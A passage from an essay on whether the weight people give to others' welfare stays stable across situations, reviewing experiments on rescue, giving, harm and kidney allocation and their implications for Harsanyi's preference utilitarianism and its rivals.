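| Has no preference | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Changes her mind | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 50% | 50% |

The last two people have the same average and the same response instability, but the third was never undecided. Treating her as indifferent between the two patients would misrepresent her in both weeks. Only the order of her answers shows this, so researchers have to keep the dates and the repetitions. Later users of the data may have good reasons to drop them. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), for example, reuses the answers that Boerstler and colleagues collected but leaves out the repeated pairs, because they were not a random sample of possible patients.

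Averaging over many people can fail in a different way, by reversing a majority whose members answer less consistently than the minority. If everyone slips equally often, the majority looks smaller but still wins. But suppose 55% of people favour A and choose it 80% of the time, while 45% favour B and choose it 95% of the time. A then gets 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 46% of the answers, and loses. One could defend this result by arguing that firmer views should count for more, but a designer who simply averages the answers adopts that principle without having decided to.

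Small shifts in people's answers matter most when two patients are ranked closely. Freedman and colleagues found that the exact weights made little difference to who got a kidney, as long as the order of the patient profiles stayed the same. A slight shift won't move a patient whom people choose 94% of the time below one they choose 6% of the time, but it could easily reverse the order of two patients who split the answers 53 to 47, and people waver most in such close cases.

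## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases differ in who pays, in what changed between the choices, and in how good the evidence is.

| Case | Who bears the cost | What varied | How the weight moved | Strength of evidence | Could the difference matter morally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues and donations | Rescuer or donor | Whether the victim is in front of her | At least 0.1 for a rescuer, at most 0.00039 for someone who declines to donate | Weak: different people, assumed risks | Yes, because the need for donations never ends |
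| Passers-by | Passer-by | Hurry, number of other witnesses | Unclear: far fewer people helped, but costs and beliefs changed too | Moderate: random assignment, small samples | Yes |
| Dividing money | Dictator | Option to take, who held the money first | From 1 or more to 1 or less, for many people | Strong for steadiness within a task, moderate for the changes | Ownership could, an unused option hardly |
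| Avoiding requests | Possible giver | Chance to escape a request or a fact | No single weight fits | Strong that people avoid, mixed on why | Only if she has reached a limit |
| Money and pain | Decider or stranger | Who gets hurt, gain or loss | About 2 for gains, about 1 for losses | Good for gains, moderate for losses | Responsibility could, gain or loss is doubtful |
| One child and many | Donor | Number of victims, whether donors can identify them | Fell almost as fast as the number rose; identification did little | Good for numbers, poor for identification | Hardly |
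| Kidneys | The patient who misses out | Only the date | Up to 20% of answers to a pair differed from the person's usual one | Good, but over two weeks at most | No |

In most of these cases, researchers compared different groups, so we don't know how any one person would behave in both situations. The main exceptions are the dictators who could leave for $9, the people who traded money against pain, and the people who judged the same patients again. Any explanation also has to account for why people behave fairly consistently while the task stays the same but much less so when it changes, even if the other person's interests don't.

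### One preference with more inputs

Perhaps each person's w is steady, and the formula x + wy leaves out other things she cares about. She may want to do what people expect of her, to think of herself as decent, and to avoid being responsible for harm. A simple formula that includes these concerns is

U = wb − c − nD − sI − gH.

Here b is how much an option benefits the other person, and c is what she gives up by choosing it. D is how far the option falls short of what she thinks people expect, I is how selfish it makes her look to herself, and H is how much harm it makes her responsible for. The constants n, s and g are how much she minds D, I and H, respectively. All her constants, including w, stay the same across situations.

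This fits most of the cases. Hurry raises c, and other witnesses lower D if people expect less of someone in a crowd. An option to take $5 makes giving nothing look better, which lowers D and I. A shopper who walks round to another door accepts a small c to avoid a larger nD. A participant who leaves the other person's payoff hidden can take the larger sum and keep I low. The extra 20p that Crockett's participants may have charged for shocking a stranger is gH. In the bird survey, D depends on whether the donation is decent, not on the number of birds, so the rise from $80 for 2,000 birds to $88 for 200,000 implies that wb is about 0.004 cents per extra bird.

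Two results don't fit the formula. The Beijing students were just as responsible for a shock when avoiding a loss as when making a gain, so gH should have been the same in both cases. Someone who sees the same two patients again should give the same answer unless she is indifferent, because nothing in the formula has changed. Economists usually deal with changed answers by adding a random error.

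The formula can also explain how one person could go into a river for a stranger and refuse to donate $5,500, but only by putting a very large dollar figure on how bad she would feel about walking away. Suppose she gives a stranger a weight of 0.00039, the highest that is consistent with her refusal. Raising the stranger's chance of survival by 50 percentage points is then worth $2,750 to her, while a 5% risk of death is as bad for her as losing $710,000. She would go in only if walking away felt at least as bad as losing the difference, $707,250. Some people may well feel that way about leaving somebody to drown, but the only evidence for the figure is the rescue it is supposed to explain.

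Hodgson (2025), in *Altruism and morality*, makes this objection to utility maximisation in general. If someone prefers $4 to $5, an economist can suppose that she enjoys losing. If she orders steak one day and fish the next, the economist can suppose that she saw a television report about mad cow disease in between. Nobody can observe utility, so no set of choices can prove that a person isn't maximising it, and with enough contextual terms the theory can fit any behaviour. Hodgson accepts that an unfalsifiable framework can be a useful starting point, but he objects that this one doesn't explain why people act as they do.

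The objection succeeds if researchers infer D, I and H from the choices these terms are meant to explain. It is weaker if they measure the terms separately and then predict new choices. DellaVigna and colleagues did something like this when they used a separate survey to put a price on householders' time.

*A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior* (Lugrin, Hu and Ruff, 2025) reports a larger test, with four experiments in Zurich and 575 participants. In each situation, two players had earned points worth one Swiss franc each. Player A could take a bonus of two, four or six points, but doing so left player B with nothing. If A turned the bonus down, both kept what they had earned. In one experiment, 75 people rated how socially appropriate each choice was. In another, 70 different people made the choices for real money.

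The average rating of taking the bonus accounted for 77% of the variation between situations in how often people took it. A norm measured in one group therefore predicted the behaviour of another. This doesn't prove that the norm influenced anyone, because ratings and choices both varied with the stakes. People judged taking the bonus more leniently, and took it more often, when it was large and B had little to lose.

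The ratings were much worse at predicting which individuals would be generous. Among 72 people who both rated and chose, ratings and choices were not significantly correlated. Among another 358 people, those who were more lenient about taking the bonus made fewer generous choices, but the correlation of −0.36 accounts for only 13% of the variation. It is plausible that people agree about D and differ in n, how much they mind falling short, but researchers would then also need a separate measure of n.

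*Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs* notes that earlier tests of such formulas relied on artificial, repetitive choices. It reports that costs, benefits and individual disposition also predict helping in more natural scenarios.

### Several motives and the cues that trigger them

Another explanation is that people have several motives, and cues in the situation determine which are active. A groan from a doorway may arouse sympathy, while a collector's greeting may arouse a fear of looking mean. The constants w, n, s and g in the formula would then themselves change between situations.

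Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, suggest that up to three systems drive prosocial behavior. A goal-directed system chooses actions for their expected consequences, a habitual system repeats actions that were rewarded in the past, and a Pavlovian system produces evolved reflexes. If so, a rescuer who acts from habit and a donor who compares charities may not be giving the same weight to others' welfare, even if they are the same person.

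Lugrin and colleagues tried to measure separate motives in each person. Their model includes a general leaning towards the generous or the selfish option, a concern for the other player's outcome, and a choice between two goals: making the total as large as possible or protecting whoever has least. It also allows for framing. In some rounds A had to destroy B's points to get the bonus. In others a lottery had already wiped them out, and A could restore them by giving up the bonus. For someone who cares about the total and has no general leaning, the value of turning down the bonus, ignoring framing, simplifies to

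γp − b,

where p is B's points, b is now the bonus, and γ (gamma) is her concern for the other player's outcome. In this special case γ is simply w.

The researchers sorted the people who made choices in the second and third experiments into four types. About 20% were selfish whatever the stakes, and 25% were generous unless the bonus was large. Another 39% took the bonus when it was worth more than B would lose, and 16% took it only when B had little to lose. All four types gave similar ratings of what was appropriate.

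People's judgements were much more alike than their behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating that the 72 people gave to taking the bonus was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.13. They made the generous choice 47% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. But the researchers paid participants for matching the most common rating, so the ratings show what people thought others would say, and participants' own standards may differ more.

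The study gives good evidence that people have different motives, but weaker evidence that cues switch motives on and off within a person. People rated destroying B's points as about 7% less appropriate than failing to restore them, but the framing changed their choices by only 2.5%. Learning what others had done had a larger effect on choices. People made the generous choice about 6.5 percentage points more often after seeing a mostly generous group, and about 10.7 points less often after seeing a selfish one. Even then, 73% of participants across all versions of this experiment stayed in the same type.

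*The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* fits the idea of a motive that switches off more closely. Participants could pay to punish someone who had treated a third person unfairly, or to help the victim. A model with seven motives best fitted their behaviour across 100 situations, first with 157 people in a laboratory and then with 1,258 online. When intervening was costly, people behaved as if the inequality between the other two barely existed. Their concern about it seemed to shrink, not just to be outweighed by the higher price. A model with seven motives can fit many patterns of behaviour, though the researchers preregistered the online replication.

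Evolutionary psychologists have proposed an explanation for why motives depend on cues. In *The ecological rationality of helping others*, Sznycer, Delton and colleagues (2019) argue that people help strangers partly because, for our ancestors, a stranger could become a long-term partner. Help is most valuable to people in need, so helping them then is a good way to start a relationship. In the first experiment, 132 students chose between money for themselves and $19 for a stranger, with a 1-in-36 chance that one choice would be carried out. The average weight they gave the stranger's money relative to their own was 0.26 when the stranger seemed to be doing well, and 0.60 when the stranger had been ill and was short of money.

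This might not be the big change in w that it appears to be, because a constant weight on welfare would produce the same answers if $19 does the struggling student 2.3 times as much good.

In a second experiment, students also learned how much the stranger would sacrifice for them. They would give up about $13 to bring a generous stranger $21, compared with $6 for a selfish one, and need made no significant difference overall. Sznycer and colleagues conclude that need matters only when the stranger hasn't already proved to be a good partner. This conclusion fits their theory, but it depends on an interaction that was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). They also suggest that people respond more to one victim than to thousands because nobody can form a relationship with an anonymous crowd. If that were the reason, showing donors a victim's photograph and name should reliably increase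 donations, but it doesn't.

The psychologist Sydney Levine and her colleagues have a contractualist account of why moral judgements vary, in which good judgements approximate the agreement that the people affected would reach by bargaining, and everyday rules spare them from bargaining each time. People would plausibly agree to a rule that requires easy rescues, since anybody might fall into a river. They might not agree to a rule that requires almost unlimited giving, because donors would get little in return, though the children who need malaria nets would presumably demand more than they get now. On this account, some of the variation in D comes from reasonable rules, but the account doesn't predict that people will change their minds about the same two patients.

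### Preferences made at the moment of choice

People may also not have a complete set of weights in advance. Someone who has never thought about how much a stranger's pain matters may work out an answer when a researcher asks her, using whatever the question brings to mind, and then stick to it. Her answers would be consistent within one questionnaire but could change in the next.

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) argue for a version of this in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. They asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war it is certain to win. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save a larger number of soldiers. Participants could choose to bomb as much as possible, not to bomb at all, or in most scenarios something in between. They judged 21 scenarios with different numbers of lives at stake,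 then judged the same 21 with a different description of who had consented. In one description, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

The researchers tested consistency with GARP, as Andreoni and Miller did for gifts of money. Depending on the description, between 71% and 78% of participants never violated it, while simulated participants who answered at random typically violated it 61 times. Most participants chose a compromise at least once, so they weren't passing the test just by always giving the same extreme answer.

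The descriptions did change their judgements. Guzmán and colleagues fitted the average answers with the function

v = α^(1/σ) c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) s^((σ−1)/σ),

where c and s are now the numbers of civilians and soldiers who survive, α is the weight on civilians, and σ describes how readily people trade one group against the other. When equal numbers of each survive, one more civilian is worth (α/(1 − α))^(1/σ) times as much as one more soldier.

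| Description | α | σ | Value of a civilian relative to a soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 0.49 | 1.98 | 0.98 |
| Neither group was willing | 0.61 | 1.99 | 1.25 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 1.88 | 2.1 |

About 78% of participants gave different answers under their two descriptions, and most of them were perfectly consistent within each description. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind builds a temporary ranking for each dilemma and then finds the best available option. This would explain why answers are steady within a task but change between tasks. But someone with a permanent ranking that takes consent into account would give the same answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that context-dependent weights can be orderly, but it does little to show that people make them up on the spot.

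The claim that these judgements are intuitive also needs some care, because the study asked people what they felt was right but didn't measure how they reached their answers. The researchers argue that nobody could stay consistent by conscious reasoning, which would mean keeping track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes. But people can make consistent compromises without a hidden calculation. Someone who always chose the halfway point would save half the civilians and half the soldiers, just as if she were maximising c × s. Apart from rounding and the six scenarios that offered only the two extremes, she would pass the test without keeping track of any comparisons. Most people can't have done this, because on average they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers.

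The psychologist Joshua Greene explains moral dilemmas as a conflict between emotional alarms and deliberate reasoning. He has replied that his theory allows for compromises, but Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues argue in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that it still doesn't explain why people's compromises are consistent with one another.

Cases in which nothing relevant changes are a better test of whether people construct preferences. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, models of the same person in two sessions agreed more often than models of two different people, which wouldn't have happened if people invented their weights afresh each time. The agreement was a little less than halfway between the level for two different people and the level for perfectly steady people, but random slips lower it, so people's weights are probably steadier than that suggests.

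So people have already settled much of their answer before such a task, and they seem to work out the rest when asked. The order of the questions can affect the part they work out. People who first name a sum for one child later offer more for the whole group, though the children's needs are the same. A fixed formula cannot explain this effect, unless naming a sum for one child changes what a person thinks others expect of her.

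### Which differences people could defend

Knowing what causes a difference doesn't settle whether it is justified, since a person may endorse a reaction whatever its origin. Researchers have rarely shown people their two choices side by side, so any sorting of the cases depends partly on guesses about what people would say if they saw both.

Some differences are easy to defend. A student who hurries past the man in the doorway may have the same w as one who stops. Demanding more money to hurt a stranger than to be hurt oneself fits a common view about responsibility. It is also reasonable to let someone keep the money he worked for, to stop donating after reaching a limit, and to give more weight to conscripts than to volunteers.

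It is less clear that the gap between rescues and donations is justified. A rescuer may be the only person on the river bank, while the need for malaria nets is endless. These are reasons for some difference, but they don't obviously justify a factor of 260. The effect of other witnesses is also doubtful, because although a lone witness may well have a stronger duty, the students in the seizure experiment didn't give that as their defence.

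Dictators who give less because they could also have taken money would find that hard to justify, since the other student's needs are the same. The Beijing students would find it similarly hard to justify a claim that avoiding a small loss is a better excuse for hurting a stranger than making a small gain. A shopper who gives when asked would struggle to justify taking a detour to avoid being asked, unless she has reached her limit.

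People are most clearly inconsistent when their own judgements count against one of their choices. People offer no more for eight sick children than for one, yet most prefer to help the larger group when they can compare the two. Some people in Vienna broke a rule about food aid that they had just endorsed. Other people act on another person's payoff when they see it, but avoid seeing it so that they can keep the money. They also fail by their own standards, because they have shown that they consider the payoff relevant.

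Changing one's mind about the same two patients also belongs in this group, but only if the person had a preference between them and learned nothing new in the meantime.

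## What unstable weights mean for preference-based ethics

If the weight people give to others' interests sometimes changes for reasons they wouldn't defend, anyone who builds an ethical theory on preferences has to say which weights count, or why none do. The economist John Harsanyi developed one of the most detailed theories of this kind. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), he gives each person two sets of preferences. Her *personal preferences* guide her everyday behaviour, and usually favour herself, her family and her friends over strangers. Her *moral preferences* give everyone's interests, including her own, the same weight. They guide her thinking only when she makes herself take an impartial attitude, which may be very rare.

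To show what impartiality requires, Harsanyi imagines someone choosing between two social systems without knowing which position she would occupy in either. If there are n positions, she has a 1/n chance of each, so her expected utility is

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n,

where U₁ is the utility of the person in the top position, and so on. If three people would have utilities of 12, 4 and 2 under one system and 5 each under the other, she should choose the first, because its average is 6.

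Harsanyi also derives this result from axioms. Everyone's personal preferences must be consistent, and so must the moral preferences of the person judging. If somebody prefers one option and nobody prefers the other, the judge must prefer the first option too. The judge therefore ranks options by a weighted sum of people's utilities, and treating people equally makes the weights equal.

In Harsanyi's theory, each person's utility represents her personal preferences. However, he replaces *manifest* preferences, which people show in their behaviour, with *true* preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for choosing. He also excludes antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism or envy, even if they are true preferences.

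### Where an unstable weight enters

Harsanyi's average gives everyone's utility equal weight, however people behave. But a person's utility depends partly on the weights she gives to other people, so if those weights change, the average can change too.

Suppose Ben cares only about himself, while Ann cares about her own welfare plus w times Ben's. Clavien and Chapuisat (2016) call this form of preference "degree altruism" in *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism*. Leaving aside Ann's concern for Ben, policy X is worth 10 to her and 4 to him, and policy Y is worth 5 to her and 8 to him. Adding up both people's satisfaction gives 10 + 4(1 + w) for X and 5 + 8(1 + w) for Y, so Y wins if w is above 0.25.

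| w | Ann's satisfaction (X, Y) | Total satisfaction (X, Y) | Ann prefers | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 5 | 14, 13 | X | X |
| 0.2 | 10.8, 6.6 | 14.8, 14.6 | X | X |
| 0.3 | 11.2, 7.4 | 15.2, 15.4 | X | Y |
| 1 | 14, 13 | 18, 21 | X | Y |
| 1.5 | 16, 17 | 20, 25 | Y | Y |

A planner who inferred Ann's weight from a gift in a dictator game would choose Y, while one who inferred it from her refusal to donate $5,500 would choose X, even though Ann's and Ben's interests would be the same in both cases.

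With only two people, this can happen only in fairly close cases. If Ann loses L and Ben gains G under Y, then Y wins when (1 + w)G is more than L. If w is between 0 and 1, its value can change the result only when Ann's loss is between one and two times Ben's gain. Y wins if her loss is smaller than that, and X wins if it is larger.

Small weights matter much more when many people hold them. If N onlookers each give Ben a weight of w, his gain counts 1 + Nw times. With a million onlookers and a weight of one hundred-thousandth, it counts 11 times, so a slight rise in public sympathy for Ben could make his gain outweigh a serious loss to someone the public has never heard of.

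The problem arises when people's concern for each other is uneven. If everyone gives everyone else the same weight, changing that weight doesn't change the ranking of policies. For example, if Ben cared about Ann as much as she cares about him, the totals would be 14(1 + w) and 13(1 + w), and X would win at any positive w.

Leaving out antisocial preferences can also, oddly, make someone who is indifferent on average count as caring. Suppose Ann's weight for a colleague is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the rest of the time. Her average weight is zero, but it rises to 0.05 if her ill will is counted as zero.

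Harsanyi accepts that people's behaviour is seldom fully consistent. If Ann's true preferences give other people's welfare a steady weight, w, the planner should use that weight. If the weight varies even in her true preferences, no single utility function represents them, and the planner has no definite utility for Ann to include in the total.

### Counting Ben twice

At w = 0.3, Ann prefers policy X by 3.8 points and Ben prefers policy Y by 4, so Y wins. If Ann had not cared about Ben at all, X would have won.

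The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to utilitarian calculations like this one, which counts Ben's gain once because he wants it and again, in part, because Ann wants it for him. People's shares then depend partly on how much others like them. The obvious remedy is to count only self-regarding preferences, which are about a person's own life. X then wins by 14 to 13, whatever w is. Robert Goodin has also defended filtering preferences before counting them.

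This remedy can break Harsanyi's rule that a judge should prefer what somebody prefers and nobody opposes. When w is 1.5, Ann and Ben both prefer Y, but the planner still chooses X. Weights that high are plausible, since Crockett's participants gave a stranger's pain a weight of about 2.

The remedy also ignores much of what people want. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi insists that altruistic desires are genuine. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want their children to be happy, and any pleasure they get from helping is secondary. The philosopher R. M. Hare, in an essay printed alongside Harsanyi's earlier one, argues that a clear-headed man might want above all that his children should not starve after his death. Hare thinks that someone who promises the dying man to look after them and then breaks that promise harms him, although he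 will never know.

A defender of the remedy can reply that the children's own interests already count in full. Harsanyi's principle of "preference autonomy" also concerns what is good or bad for a given individual. If Ann wants Ben to do well for his own sake, leaving that wish out of the measure of *her* good is consistent with her reason for having it. But it isn't always clear which preferences are self-regarding. Harsanyi mentions the wish that one's favourite team should win, and the wish to contribute something worthwhile to science or the arts.

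*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* proposes a compromise. If Ben's success makes Ann happy, her happiness counts because it is part of her own welfare. If she wants him to succeed but would feel no happier, her wish doesn't count, because that would count his welfare more than once. w can still affect the result by changing how Ann feels. But when a photograph of Ben moves her, the extra happiness a planner counts is a real change in her welfare, even if she can't justify her reaction.

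### Discarding distorted choices

Other theorists keep preferences about other people but discard unreliable evidence of them. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel distinguish between the objects a person can choose and the *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the setting that may affect her choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, if she chooses the same one of two objects under all ancillary conditions, the planner accepts that choice as her preference. Otherwise the planner accepts that there is no clear answer to which one she prefers.

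Suppose Ann's choices imply a w of 0.1 in some settings and 0.5 in others. The planner can tell that she would give up $5 to bring Ben $100 and would not give up $60, but not whether she would give up $30. If her weight for strangers ranged from 0.00039 to 1, as the choices in earlier sections would allow, the planner could tell that she would give up 3 cents to bring a stranger $100, but not whether she would give up 5 cents or $99.

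To reduce this uncertainty, Bernheim and Rangel suggest ignoring choices someone made when something impaired her attention or her ability to process information or act as she intended. This works well for a student who hurried past the man in the doorway without realising that he might need help. It works less well for the students in Beijing, who had the relevant facts on the screen, or for people who change their answers about the same two patients, since carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason they change them.

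The planner also has to decide what counts as an ancillary condition. A rescuer's choices alone can't show whether being the only person on the river bank counts as one, so the planner has to make a moral judgement before starting the procedure.

### Preferences beneath the errors

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a person's ranking of two options that takes account of everything she thinks relevant to their value. A preference in this sense is more like a judgement than a feeling, so she can get it wrong. Hausman recommends that economists *purify* preferences of mistake and distortion before using them to measure welfare.

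Infante and colleagues describe a statistical version of this, which Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor takes the patient's answers to an earlier survey and fits a model to them that includes known biases, such as loss aversion. She then sets the biases to zero and chooses according to the preferences that remain.

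A planner could treat concern for others in the same way, by estimating how much Ann minds disappointing people, looking selfish and being responsible for harm, and then removing whatever distorts her concern for Ben. This requires knowing which influences are distortions, but the model only estimates how strong each one is. Ann may agree that fear of disappointing a collector is a distortion, yet still regard her reluctance to cause harm as one of her deepest convictions.

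Infante and colleagues doubt that people always have a true preference. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same tastes and feelings as Joe but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may still not settle which is more valuable to him overall. If he then takes whichever is displayed more prominently, he makes no error of reasoning.

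If a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference between cake and fruit that Joe did not already have. Infante and colleagues argue that purification therefore assumes an "inner rational agent", whose complete and consistent preferences are hidden beneath ordinary psychology.

The argument applies at least as well to concern for strangers. A version of Ann with SuperReasoner's powers would know how much a malaria net helps a child and what else she could do with her money. She might still feel more sympathy when she saw a photograph, and she could not calculate how much of her own welfare to give up for a stranger's. Thoma (2020) calls this critique powerful in a review of the book in which Sugden develops it.

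Infante and colleagues don't rule out all purification. They accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake. The same goes for people who offer no more to help eight sick children than to help one, though correcting that mistake wouldn't settle how much each child should count.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purifying preferences without assuming that people have a rational agent inside them. It distinguishes procedural rationality from structural rationality, which usually means that a person's attitudes fit together. A person's purified preferences might then be the ones they would have if their attitudes were coherent, whether or not any process in their mind could produce them. This answers the objection that purification relies on bad psychology, but many different weights on other people's interests could be coherent.

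This is less of a problem for Hausman than for the economists who share his method. He denies that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well. He treats preferences only as evidence of welfare, and thinks they are best used this way when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. Ann's concern for Ben is therefore poor evidence of her own welfare, even if it is steady. Hausman also doesn't claim that sound reasoning always produces a complete ranking. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their reply to him, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

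### Better-informed preferences

Harsanyi's own answer is to use the preferences people would have with better information. In one of his examples, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it will cure him. If he knew the facts he would prefer medicine A, so that is his informed preference. Harsanyi also discusses painkillers for terminally ill patients. Most would presumably want them, but Freud refused strong ones because he preferred torment to being unable to think clearly. Harsanyi thinks we must accept a patient's own considered judgement in such cases.

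Choosing how much weight to give strangers is mostly like Freud's decision about how much a clear mind was worth to him, rather than Ron's mistake about what will cure him. Better information can correct a false belief about charities, but someone who already knows what her money would do still has to decide how much a stranger's life matters to her.

Reflection might lead Ann to more than one answer, as it led Yudkowsky to multiply his concern and Dai to divide his. It is also hard to say which state of mind is best for choosing, because sympathy may show her what a child's suffering is like or may make her exaggerate its importance. If calm reflection gives her a w of 0.1 and sympathetic reflection gives her 0.4, we can't use Harsanyi's definition to choose between them unless we already know which state is more rational. A planner could rely only on conclusions that hold for both weights,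 but then couldn't choose between X and Y, since the threshold is 0.25.

Harsanyi also excludes what he calls spurious preferences, including those based on self-deception. Some people pretend to have a preference they think is fashionable, and may end up not knowing what they really prefer. A dictator who plans an even split because it makes her feel generous might be one of them. Excluding her gift would remove some misleading evidence, but would not give the planner another weight to use instead.

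*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* goes further and recommends discounting preferences that come from inborn or acquired tendencies to be irrational, such as caring too little about future welfare or pursuing biological fitness at the expense of one's own welfare. Favouring one's own children may well have evolved because it increases fitness, so that preference might be discounted too. The more such tendencies a theorist removes, the less the result depends on what people prefer.

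### Moral judgements instead of choices

Perhaps ethics should start from what people think is right, since they often fail to act on it. Amartya Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that a single ranking can't represent someone's welfare, choices and moral views at once. He distinguished *sympathy*, in which other people's suffering makes you feel worse, from *commitment*, in which you act for their sake even though you expect to be worse off.

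In one of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when the second takes the large one, although he admits he would have taken the small one himself. If he would have chosen it out of sympathy, he has lost nothing by getting it anyway. His annoyance suggests that he would have been following a rule, and expected the other boy to follow it too. Instead of a single preference ranking, Sen proposes letting people rank different rankings, so that someone could act selfishly and still judge it morally better to act on a more generous ranking.

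Harsanyi's moral preferences are also separate from ordinary choices. They give everyone equal weight by definition, so their w is always 1, but experiments suggest that people's actual moral judgements often don't give everyone equal weight.

Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, asked students in San Diego to divide lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya, one of which would receive $10. A computer had already allocated ten of the 20 tickets, and the student allocated the rest. If the computer had given all ten of its tickets to one family, students usually gave their ten to the other, so that each family had an even chance. If the winning ticket was one of the student's ten, the researchers then told the student so and let them change their allocation. Most of those who changed it split their ten tickets evenly. Across the four main versions of the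 experiment, in 44% of these decisions the student first equalised the families' overall chances and then switched to an even split of their own tickets.

A student who always does this gives Family A a 75% chance overall instead of an equal chance, because Family A wins whenever the winning ticket is one of the computer's and half the time when it isn't. Her two decisions conflict if we judge them by outcomes.

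The students mostly saw no conflict, and some explained that they had used the same reasoning both times. In another version, they could give up the opportunity to revise. Students who had equalised the overall chances gave it up 42% of the time, compared with 53% for those who had split their own tickets evenly from the start. If students had regarded their revisions as lapses, those most likely to revise should have been keenest to prevent them. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a steady preference for a simple rule, which is roughly to treat equally deserving people equally whenever you have to decide.

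This supports Sen, since choices that look inconsistent can come from one principle. But Harsanyi can't easily build on that principle. The researchers offered to raise the prize if a student gave all her tickets to the family she had given fewer to. If the families are equally deserving and equally poor, Harsanyi's impartial judge doesn't mind which of them gets a ticket, so he would accept the offer for any increase in the prize. Students refused an extra 10 cents 75% of the time and an extra $5 almost half the time. A strict preference for equal chances breaks one of the consistency conditions that Harsanyi imposes on moral preferences, so he would have to say that these students were irrational.

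The rule's result also depends on when somebody asks. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that a society of such people would design policies to equalise opportunities, then undermine them once its members knew who had won and lost. Hare's account could explain the rule without making it fundamental. He argues that people should learn fairly simple principles because following them usually works best, while the right action in a particular case depends on more detailed reasoning. People's fairness judgements would then be useful guides, but the theory would need some other foundation.

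Moral principles also seem to vary more between situations than generosity does. In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) gave 593 people, mostly students, six decisions in which the better outcome required breaking a moral or other rule. In one, a charity for children with cancer received €15 only if the participant told a lie that cost another person €2. In another, the charity received the money only if the participant anonymously declared support for destroying the environment. Depending on the decision, between 20% and 44% followed the rule even though the outcome was worse.

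Hardly anyone followed the rule consistently. The table compares the results with what would happen if everybody had a one-in-three chance of following the rule each time, regardless of their other decisions.

| Times a participant followed the rule | Observed | If decisions were independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9% |
| One | 27% | 26% |
| Two or three | 50% | 55% |
| Four or more | 10% | 10% |

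The researchers found that participants' six decisions were largely uncorrelated. One was a version of the trolley problem, in which a donation for tuberculosis treatment could save either one life or three. Whether people were willing to give up the one life to save the three predicted almost nothing about their other decisions. Confusion is unlikely to explain this, because when the researchers changed the payoffs so that following the rule also produced the better outcome, 88% to 96% of a separate group chose that option.

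The same 593 people were much more consistent when they divided money between themselves and others. The amount they gave in a dictator game correlated with five other measures of generosity at between 0.2 and 0.65. This is evidence against the idea that moral judgements are a firmer foundation than choices. The evidence isn't decisive, because a person can object to lying but not to paying a bribe without contradicting herself. And as with the kidney donors, stable differences between people don't show that w is constant.

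### Doing without preferences

A more radical response is to base ethics on something other than preferences. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* follows the philosopher John Broome in restating Harsanyi's theorems in terms of value, so that U represents how good an option is for a person, whether or not she prefers it. If X is worth 10 to Ann in this sense, her concern for Ben affects the total only if caring about him, or seeing him do well, is itself good for her.

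The theory then needs some other account of what is good for people. Harsanyi rejected pleasure, the classical utilitarians' answer, because people also want things such as real achievements and would not want happiness based on illusions. He rejected G. E. Moore's "mental states of intrinsic worth" because nobody could say clearly which states those were. Measuring happiness would not remove the instability either. Infante and colleagues cite evidence that people's judgements of how satisfied they are with life depend on what they are thinking about at the time.

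Sugden gives up trying to measure welfare. Collins writes in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with contractarianism, which looks for arrangements that everyone has reason to accept. Sugden values people's opportunities to get what they want, even if what they want changes with the setting. Joe can take the cake on Monday and the fruit on Tuesday, and nobody has to decide which he really prefers.

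Giving people more opportunities suits choices about what to eat in a cafeteria better than choices about whether to rescue someone. Joe bears the consequences of his own changing tastes, but when a donor's preferences change, the consequences fall on a child who needs a malaria net. Ann and Ben also disagree about X and Y, so giving each of them more opportunities doesn't settle which policy to adopt. And people sometimes pay to lose an opportunity, as some participants in a dictator game did when they left with $9 instead of dividing $10.

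### Which theories need a stable weight

For some theories, then, unstable weights are a problem at the foundation, while others can ignore them.

| What the theory uses | Does it need a stable w? |
|---|---|
| Everyone's preferences, except ill will | Yes, at least when concern is uneven and w could affect the result |
| Self-regarding preferences, counted equally | No |
| Preferences as evidence of a person's own welfare | No, because concern for others is weak evidence of it |
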